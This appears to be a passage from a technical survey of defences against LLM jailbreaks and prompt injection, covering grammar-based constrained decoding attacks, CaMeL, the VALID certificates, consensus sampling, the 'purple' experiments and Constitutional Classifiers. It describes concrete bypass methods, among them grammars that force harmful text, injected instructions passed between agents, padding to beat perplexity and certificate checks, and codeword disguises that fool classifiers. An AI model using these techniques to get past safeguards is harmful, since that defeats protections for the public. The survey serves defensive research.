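CodeSpear uses an ordinary grammar, but an attacker can do more with one written for the attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this a Constrained Decoding Attack in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, a paper for the security conference ACM CCS. Where a grammar allows only one continuation, the model has to write it, however unlikely it was. The attacker can therefore put chosen text into the reply and let the model continue from there. Attackers can exploit the same tendency to continue by writing the opening of the model's reply, which some companies' interfaces allow, but a grammar can fix much more of the reply.

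In the simpler version of the attack, the harmful request appears in the grammar in plain words, and a filter that reads the grammar stops most attempts. The stronger version splits the request between the prompt and the grammar so that neither part looks harmful. Averaged over five test collections, it succeeded on 94.3% to 99.5% of requests to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-4o, a guard that read both parts together reduced the success rate only from 99.8% to 75.8%.

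Training against harmful continuations helped somewhat. On 50 requests to Llama-3-8B, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of the simpler version of the attack from 84% to 32%. When they combined the grammar with a jailbreak prompt, the defended model still complied with 78% of the requests. Nobody has reported testing CodeShield against grammars that force text.

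The attacker needs control of the grammar. A malicious customer might have it, but so might whoever runs an outside tool or another company's server, because AI applications often take the format for a reply from these sources. If the source is malicious, the user may be innocent, and the attack resembles a prompt injection.

A developer who sets the grammar and lets nobody else change it avoids these attacks. A company that accepts grammars from customers could restrict them to an approved list, but CodeSpear shows that even a standard Python grammar should be approved only if the model can behave safely within it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a refusal token that no grammar can mask. With this token, the refusal in the earlier example would keep its probability of 0.95, but the customer's software would also have to handle refusals that don't fit its format.

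### CaMeL and limits on actions

An AI agent uses tools to do things like send email or move money, and these actions can matter more than its words. They are also easier to restrict, because a developer can list the tools and write rules for each. CaMeL, a system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), applies such rules to protect agents from malicious text in the documents and messages they read. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

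1. The user's request goes to a privileged model, which never sees outside text. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that contains all the tool calls the task may need.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. If a step involves understanding outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value of a set type, such as an email address.
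4. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The email might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox, but the program has no step that forwards anything. The email might also give the attacker's address as Bob's. An earlier design by Willison, which had the two models but no capabilities, would have sent the reminder there. CaMeL treats the address as untrusted because it came from the email. The interpreter sends the reminder only if the address is a known contact or the user approves it.

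Outside text can still determine which of two planned branches the program runs, and it can change the content of a message the user asked the agent to send. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a calendar entry can change the summary sent to the user's boss.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on its interpreter tracking every value correctly, which nobody has proved. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in this tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The researchers built a replacement interpreter with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

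### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a test that gives agents everyday tasks and plants malicious instructions in what their tools return. Garby and colleagues ran its 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. The agents completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs with policy checks off, and 18 each with the checks on.

All 588 attacked runs that finished with the checks on resisted the attack. With the checks off, only five of 622 attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from writing the program before reading any outside text. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the program didn't contain. Some of the successful attacks involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model had written a program with a branch for every available tool, so the file's instructions could determine which tool ran. The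 checks therefore prevented few attacks and had large drawbacks, though even a few successful attacks on a bank account may be too many.

Other researchers measured similar losses of utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded on the full AgentDojo benchmark, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for each of two other defences. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and had a utility of 31.0% across seven agents. It completed no tasks for the three agents with the most open-ended tasks, because the privileged model couldn't write a full program in advance.

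In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the planted instructions to target each defence. CaMeL was still the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of five models.

A low attack success rate can be partly a result of failed tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the user's task had also failed in many of the cases where CaMeL stopped an attack. The program often gathered the information but ended before the final action. If that action is a payment, ending early also prevents a payment to an attacker.

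Some tasks conflict with the design however good the model is. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the actions are in the outside text, which the privileged model is not allowed to read. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen also fit the design poorly, since they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. Policies were little help here, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. For instance, where the program allowed for closing a real cookie notice, a fake one could lead the agent to click on an advertisement.

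### The trusted user

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and everything else as untrusted, so its protection depends on getting that division right. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The second sent the summary in a message to the third, which treated that message as its user's request. The third agent's privileged model then read the planted instruction and emailed the data to an outside address.

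The remedy was to send untrusted values between agents separately from the instructions. In a larger test, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none succeeded with the remedy.

In a jailbreak, the untrustworthy party is the user. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that the system assumes the user's request is harmless and doesn't inspect the agent's final answer to the user. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists the same assumption among its limitations. If a user asks for help with fraud, the privileged model receives the request as a trusted instruction and can write a program to carry it out. The quarantine and the tags would keep other people's text from changing that program, just as they would for a harmless request.

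An operator can still write policies that restrict the user, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount. These work as well against a malicious user as against a malicious email, as long as the harm requires a tool the policy covers. But a user who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only text, which the program can get from a model and return without calling any tool that has a policy. In that case, only the models' refusal training can prevent the harm.

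## Proving a bound on forbidden outputs

A grammar that permits ordinary prose also permits harmful instructions. A developer who can't make harmful instructions impossible might still prove that the system is very unlikely to write them. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, developed such a proof for chatbots with a narrow purpose. In their example, a health advice chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user appends an adversarial suffix. Forbidding every topic outside the chatbot's purpose avoids much of the difficulty of defining harm. The resulting certificate covers every possible prompt, unlike those for defences such as erase-and-check, which cover only limited changes to a prompt.

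### Atomic and domain certificates

Let x be a prompt, y a reply and F the set of replies the developer wants to prevent. F can leave out off-topic replies that nobody would bother to extract, such as gibberish. It can also include harmless replies, such as love poems, which a developer might forbid because writing them for thousands of users would cost money.

An atomic certificate concerns one exact reply. It is a number ε_y such that

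P(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A domain certificate is a single number ε that works for the whole forbidden set:

P(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every reply y in F.

The domain certificate therefore limits the probability of each forbidden reply, but not the total probability of all of them, which can be far higher.

An ordinary language model has no useful certificate of either kind. If a user tells it to repeat a sentence, it can become very likely to output that sentence, and the only bound anyone can prove is the trivial ε = 1.

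### How VALID works

Emde and colleagues obtain certificates with an algorithm called VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal). It combines a general model L, which generates the replies, with a much smaller guide model G. The developer trains G from scratch on permitted material only, and G never receives the prompt.

1. L writes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. VALID computes L(y | x), the probability L gave the reply, and G(y), the probability that G would write the same text unprompted.
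3. If log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, VALID releases the reply.
4. Otherwise it discards the reply and L tries again. After T failed tries, VALID abstains.

The developer chooses k, the maximum number of bits per token by which L's log probability may exceed G's on average. At k = 3, L may give each token, on average, up to eight times the probability that G gives it.

The proof follows from step 3. VALID can release y only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). The probability that L proposes y on any one try is L(y | x), so the probability that a try ends with the release of y is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). If the condition fails, that probability is zero. Adding up at most T tries gives

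M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y),

where M is the complete system.

No prompt can violate the bound, because the prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. This holds even if the attacker knows every weight in both models, and whether they found the prompt with GCG, reinforcement learning or a lucky guess. The prompt affects only L(y | x), and VALID always rejects y when L(y | x) is above the limit.

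Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the reply "The cow drinks milk". A model is very likely to give this reply if the user tells it to repeat the sentence, less likely if the user asks what cows drink, and even less likely if the user asks which animal drinks milk. If VALID rejects the reply to the question about cows, it also rejects it after the instruction to repeat it. To get a forbidden reply past VALID, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the reply improbable enough, which defeats much of the purpose of the attack.

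Suppose a forbidden reply has 50 tokens, k is 3, and G gives each token a probability of 2⁻⁸. Then G(y) is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, the allowance is 2¹⁵⁰, and the bound is T × 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about T × 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. For a permitted reply of the same length, G might give each token a probability of 2⁻². The bound is then T × 2⁵⁰, which is above 1, so it does not restrict the reply, as the developer would want.

### From one string to every wording

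The bound of 2⁻²⁵⁰ applies to one exact string, but someone who wants instructions for a crime will accept them in any wording. Let E be a set of forbidden replies that all have N tokens, and G(E) the total probability that G gives them. Adding up the atomic bounds gives

P(the reply is in E | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(E).

With k = 3, N = 50 and one try, the bound is below 1 only if G(E) is below 2⁻¹⁵⁰. This means that G, writing freely, would have to produce a forbidden reply of that length less than once in 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. If E contained 32 choices for each of the 50 tokens, it would have 32⁵⁰ = 2²⁵⁰ members. If the bound for each member were 2⁻²⁵⁰, the bounds would add up to exactly 1. Few sentences have 32 interchangeable words in every position, but E has to cover every forbidden idea as well as every wording. When the bound is above 1, the theorem doesn't rule out forbidden text, though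 the system won't necessarily write it.

Emde and colleagues consider the sum impractical to compute because F is enormous and hard to describe, so they certify the worst single string instead. This makes their advice on choosing ε too optimistic. For a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That is about right for one string, but with 1,000 forbidden strings, each at that limit, the same certificate would allow about 315 forbidden replies a year.

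The weakness comes from making the allowance proportional to length. VALID adapts a method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, that keeps a model close to a "safe" one trained without a particular copyrighted work. In their guarantee, k is the total for the whole reply:

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(E | x) for every set E.

At k = 3, the protected model is at most eight times as likely as the safe one to produce anything in E, however many wordings E contains. But with a fixed allowance, VALID would reject most long replies. If L gives every token of a good medical answer twice the probability that G does, the log ratio reaches 100 bits after 100 tokens, far above the three allowed. Emde and colleagues therefore let the allowance grow with length, which makes the system usable but leaves little protection against a whole set of replies.

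They also hide the prompt from G, whereas the safe model of Vyas and colleagues reads it. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, that safe model will also copy it, which is acceptable for copyright because the user supplied the text. But in a jailbreak, an attacker could use the prompt to raise the bound if the safe model read it.

An attacker may also be able to exploit the allowance being an average over the reply. Suppose a prompt gets L to write 200 tokens of ordinary medical prose followed by 50 forbidden tokens. If the log ratio is one bit per token in the medical part and eight in the forbidden part, the total is 600 bits. With k = 3, the allowance for 250 tokens is 750 bits, so VALID releases the reply. VALID would reject the forbidden part on its own, because its total would be 400 bits and its allowance 150. The theorem still holds for each complete string, but the attacker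 can choose from a vast number of medical passages to use as padding.

Emde and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which L first repeats a string that G happens to rate as likely. They doubt it would work, because the attacker can't see G's scores and G has never learned how to build a bomb. But medical padding doesn't require seeing those scores, and L, not G, writes the instructions. Emde and colleagues did not test VALID against this or any other attack.

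Emde and colleagues also use only a sample of the forbidden set, computing ε as the largest atomic bound in a finite collection of off-topic texts. They prove each atomic bound, but a forbidden reply outside the collection could have a larger bound. In the experiment on computing news, the most likely texts were meaningless, such as one that repeated the name of a Canadian city, so the researchers used the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum.

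### Experiments in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions.

| Domain | General model L | Size of guide G | Training text for G | Forbidden test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 33.7 million parameters | The plays | Film reviews, an old Bible and other collections |
| Computing news | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 109.3 million | Newsgroup articles on computing | Other newsgroup topics and the texts above |
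| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | About 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of permitted texts, at least 95% of the forbidden texts in each domain had an atomic bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular long text is improbable, so these bounds are less impressive than they sound. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of one half gives a 50-token reply a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

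A more informative test compares the bound with the probability L assigned to the same text after its ordinary prompt. For medical questions, the bound was smaller by a median factor of 10²⁴, and by more than a million for 99% of the forbidden texts. This comparison makes L look safer than it would be under attack, because an attacker could find a prompt that made the text more likely.

Those texts came from existing datasets, but in deployment VALID checks replies that L writes. The next table gives the results for off-topic replies written by Llama-3-8B. For a tenth of these replies, the result was at least as bad as the figure in the last column.

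| Permitted replies rejected | Bound compared with L's probability, median | Bound compared with L's probability, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10¹⁰ times larger | 10¹⁹⁸ times larger |
| 10% | 10³³ times smaller | 10⁸ times larger |
| 20% | 10⁵⁰ times smaller | 10³ times smaller |

VALID had to reject between 10% and 20% of permitted replies for its bound to improve on L's ordinary probability for nine out of ten off-topic replies. When VALID rejected only 1%, the bound was usually no improvement.

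VALID did much better as a plain detector. On the medical datasets, with k set to 5.35, it rejected 99% of the forbidden texts and only 1% of the permitted ones. These rates were measured on ordinary text and are not a guarantee. At that k, a bound on the total probability of all forbidden 50-token replies would be below 1 only if G gave them a combined probability of less than about 10⁻⁸⁰.

The domain certificate also made the system less useful. A medical system with ε = 10⁻⁵ rejected 15% of permitted answers. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA benchmark without VALID, 66.7% with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the dataset's written answer, so the scores don't show how often VALID would have released the model's own explanation.

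The system did far worse on medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. It scored 37.1% with ε = 1, which provides no guarantee, and 14.1% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues explain that G, which was trained on PubMedQA, gave low probabilities to many answers in MMLU's different style. Both sets of questions are about medicine, so a developer would need training text that matches the ways people ask and answer questions as well as the subject.

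Allowing more tries makes VALID less restrictive and loosens the bound only a little. With T = 5, VALID rejected roughly half as many permitted replies as with T = 1 for k above 2, while the bound became only five times larger. This works only if L samples its replies at random, since at temperature zero it would generate the same text each time. The user also has to wait for a complete reply, because VALID can't test it until L has finished.

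At a 10% rejection rate, increasing the guide's size from 27 million to 60 million parameters raised the median improvement from a factor of 10²⁴ to 10³⁵, but with 184 million parameters it was 10³³. The researchers suspect that the largest guide overfitted its limited training data, although it still gave the best domain certificates.

### Repeated requests and permitted words

The bound applies to a single request, and an attacker can send many. *VA3* (Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, 2023) used repetition against the copyright method that VALID adapts. In the paper's example, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in about 459 tries. With a bound of 2⁻²⁵⁰, no feasible number of requests would make success likely. But if the bound were 10⁻⁵ and an attack succeeded at that rate, 100,000 requests would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least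 once.

A user can also collect a forbidden text in pieces. Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy the guarantee of Vyas and colleagues on every prompt and still let a user recover its training data word for word, a few bits per query. VALID has a similar gap, because G scores replies without taking the question as input. A medical chatbot must be able to answer "yes" and "no", so a user could extract a forbidden text through many yes-or-no questions, as with a system restricted to fixed labels.

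Even a permitted reply can be harmful in some contexts. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. VALID might release the same reply to a user who asks how often to shower. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that G can detect a change of topic.

G also captures meaning only to a limited extent, and Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. A medical guide might score a dangerous dose almost as highly as a safe one. So although VALID can keep a chatbot on topic, it can't ensure that the chatbot's on-topic answers are safe.

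### Could this protect a general assistant?

VALID in its current form is unsuitable for a general assistant. The developer would have to train G on everything the assistant may discuss, including chemistry, computer security and crime fiction, yet G would have to assign almost no probability to forbidden replies. These aims conflict because G would learn much of the vocabulary and phrasing of forbidden chemistry from permitted chemistry. Removing borderline material from the training data would cause more refusals, and the MMLU result suggests that refusals could be frequent.

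A guide that covered so many subjects would also need to be a large language model. Emde and colleagues chose small guides partly because there are few models trained from scratch on a single domain. In a small test on sorting and rearranging characters, a model trained like the guide produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the general model. Small guides are therefore poor substitutes for L, but a guide good enough for a general assistant might make L unnecessary.

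The closest attempt at open-ended text concerns copyright. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, trained a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters on openly licensed text only and used it to restrain Llama 3.1 70B. Instead of rejecting finished replies, their method mixes the two models' probabilities at every token,

p(v) ∝ p_safe(v)^w · p_risky(v)^(1−w),

and raises the weight w whenever the mixture would otherwise drift too far from the safe model. Tokens on which the models agree use up little of the budget, which leaves more for later. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the risky and safe models, with nearly the original fluency and accuracy. With the 70-billion-parameter model, generation took only about 1.1 times as long.

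Most of this would be useful against jailbreaks, but the guarantee is weaker than it needs to be. The main version limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the mixture and the safe model over the texts that the mixture writes. A small average still allows rare but large departures. With a budget of ten bits, the mixture could write a forbidden text one time in ten even if the safe model would write it only once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. He and colleagues also prove a version that limits the largest ratio, but they set the total budget in proportion to the maximum length, so a bound on a set of long texts still becomes very loose. Their safe model reads the prompt too, and openly licensed text isn't necessarily harmless.

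Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, obtain a useful bound on whole sets of replies. Their algorithm takes several models, and they assume that some number s of these are safe, without knowing which.

1. It picks a model at random, and that model proposes a reply.
2. Every model computes the probability it would have given the reply.
3. The algorithm accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them.
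4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose one of three models gives a malicious reply a probability of 0.3, and the two safe models each give it 10⁻⁹. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 10⁻⁹ and the average of all three is about 0.1, so the algorithm accepts the reply about once in every 100 million times it is proposed. For any set of unsafe replies, the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and this bound holds even if nobody has listed or defined the set.

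But the bound depends on how the models respond to the prompt, and they all read the same one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less useful against jailbreaks than against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, because one jailbreak often works on many models. If a jailbreak works on every model in the set, the algorithm will return the harmful reply.

The models must also agree often enough to produce an answer. If two safe models out of three share a fifth of their probability, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or about 35% for ten rounds. For long replies, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, and the algorithm would then almost always abstain. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the last step to return one of the rejected candidates, chosen for the agreement among models, instead of abstaining.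 The models agree much more easily on yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers, which a developer can also restrict with a fixed list.

Other recent work estimates the risk of harmful output without requiring two models to agree. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes a high-confidence upper bound on this risk for a given generation method, but a guardrail model decides which replies count as unsafe, so its mistakes affect the bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful reply from above and below. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because well-trained models rarely produce harmful replies. The method therefore steers generation to find more harmful replies, then corrects for the steering by using their original probability. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can produce harmful output,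 which is useful to an evaluator but doesn't prevent a jailbreak.

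## Filters that block a reply, and what they cannot recognise

A filter on a general chatbot has to judge what a reply means, whereas VALID compares probabilities. The filter can fail because its rule describes harm badly or because the system doesn't apply the rule reliably. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) studies enforcement alone by using an unambiguous rule that forbids only replies containing the word "purple".

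### Enforcing a one-word rule

Kim and colleagues generated 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", on topics from science to fairy tales. They used most of them to train three open 7-billion-parameter models to prefer answers without the word. All three models then avoided it on every test question. Next, they searched for GCG suffixes that would make the models begin their replies with "Purple", and tried further defences on top of the training. The table gives the share of test questions on which the system avoided the word, as a range over the three models.

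| Defence | Ordinary questions | GCG suffixes made for the trained model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training alone | 100% | at most 3.5% | not needed |
| Further training on GCG suffixes | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

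The adaptive attacks were simple. Against paraphrasing, the prompt told the paraphrasing model to copy the suffix unchanged. Against the perplexity filter, the researchers put a dull story about a shopping trip in front of the request five times, which lowered the average perplexity of nearly every attack below that of any ordinary prompt. (The filter scored the whole prompt, not separate windows.)

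Training made the search take more compute. On one model, GCG succeeded with a 20-token suffix and 100 steps before any training. It still succeeded after training, but it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after preference training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after training on suffixes.

A few lines of code that search the reply for "purple" enforce a ban on the word perfectly, whatever the prompt. This adds delay, because the system must check text before showing it and may have to generate a new reply.

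Once a filter can reliably block the replies it flags, its value depends on how it defines a harmful reply. Kim and colleagues showed this with DecodingTrust, a benchmark that counts a reply as toxic if an automatic toxicity detector scores it above 0.5. They blocked replies with the same detector, and measured toxicity on five models fell from 32–92% to zero, with no loss on a reading-comprehension test. The zero shows only that the filter removed every reply the benchmark would have counted as toxic, since both used the same detector. When they used HarmBench's judge model as the filter instead, it rejected 64.3% of Llama-2's answers on the reading test, which contains nothing dangerous.

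Even a rule that blocks the word "purple" misses replies that put hyphens between the letters, as in "p-u-r-p-l-e". The reader can still read the word, so if it were a secret, the reply would reveal it even though the filter had applied its rule correctly.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that Anthropic trained as filters, one for prompts and one for replies, using a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

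1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, or wrap them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents new attacks, which also go into the training data.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text to keep false alarms down.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and labels it. Its training also covers prompts meant to set up a code, so that only someone who had seen the prompt could understand the reply.

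The output classifier gives a new score after every token. The score estimates whether the complete reply will turn out harmful, and if it passes a threshold, the system stops the reply there. With y for the label of the full reply and t₁ to t_T for its tokens, the training loss is

L = λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ)), summed over k from 1 to T.

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier's knowledge of language intact. During training, p gradually shifts from the current score to the highest score so far. Using the highest score matches how the filter works in use, since one false alarm ends a reply and later tokens can't undo it.

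For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 per report. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a domain, because someone making a weapon would need help with many steps. The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, although nine answered more than six.

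One report seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply. Many of the better reports exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked innocent, and others produced very long replies that happened to contain many of the points on the grader's checklist.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for it to be deployed. A cheaper version built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% on a large automated test about chemical weapons. But people had spent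 thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version, so the low refusal rate and the human test results describe different systems. According to Anthropic's summary, somebody found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty.

### Reading both sides of the exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who scattered a question through a block of computer code and told the model to reassemble and answer it. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Two attacks of this sort also reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that a better disguise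 might reduce the model's performance less.

The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front and sent only the exchanges it flagged, about 10%, to the larger one.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations the protected model has already computed. With ψ for the activations at one token, from all layers joined together, the probe's score is

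z = w · ψ + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. On a 27-billion-parameter model this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Smoothing the score over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from stopping a reply.

Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is hard because a harmful and a harmless reply can begin with the same sentence. An ordinary loss would train the probe to score that sentence as half harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Rating the shared opening as harmless then adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm still adds a lot.

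If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system decides on the combined score

0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

The next table compares this design with the earlier ones. A jailbreak is high-risk here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

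| System | Computing cost compared with separate classifiers | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

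The saving in computation is large and clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are so small. At the separate classifiers' rate, we would expect about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps. The target questions and payments also changed during the project, which makes the systems harder to compare.

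Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025 as the baseline. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less often.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but this is modest evidence of safety against a determined expert. Nobody in the programme had found one for the lower-compute two-classifier design either, yet experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote. UK AISI's search, which uses only information about whether each query was flagged, also defeated strong deployed classifiers.

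Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are harder to manipulate than its words. This may be true for users who can't see those states, but the white-box attack on JBShield, a defence that also reads internal representations, needed only about 40 steps per prompt.

### Safeguards on the models of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now rely on filters for their most capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards, which Claude Mythos 5 lacks, that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable's classifiers also flag requests about chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement.

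The filters on Fable 5 changed twice within weeks. When the model launched, Anthropic admitted that they were "still stricter than would be ideal", as CyberScoop reported. A jailbreak then led the US government to impose export controls, and the model returned around 1 July with a new classifier. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", but that figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

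Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut of that size shows that a cautious definition can block a lot of legitimate work, even when the average refusal rate across all traffic looks tiny.

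OpenAI describes three layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model: refusal training, classifiers that run on the whole system, and later detection of misuse. The previous model, GPT-5.6, already had classifiers that read activations, and OpenAI has since improved its use of context from a user's other conversations. Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods, so this figure mainly concerns the model and not the filters around it. OpenAI also trains Astra to respond differently to users it has flagged as high-risk. It limits the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

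Some independent evidence supports using several layers. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that no single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of quality. However, they chose the attacks for their success on undefended models and limited them to a single message. An attacker who designs a prompt for a particular combination could do better.

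### Hiding a request from a cheaper filter

All these filters use less compute than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can cause a filter that sees only the prompt to fail. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick for the person who sets it and slow for everybody else.

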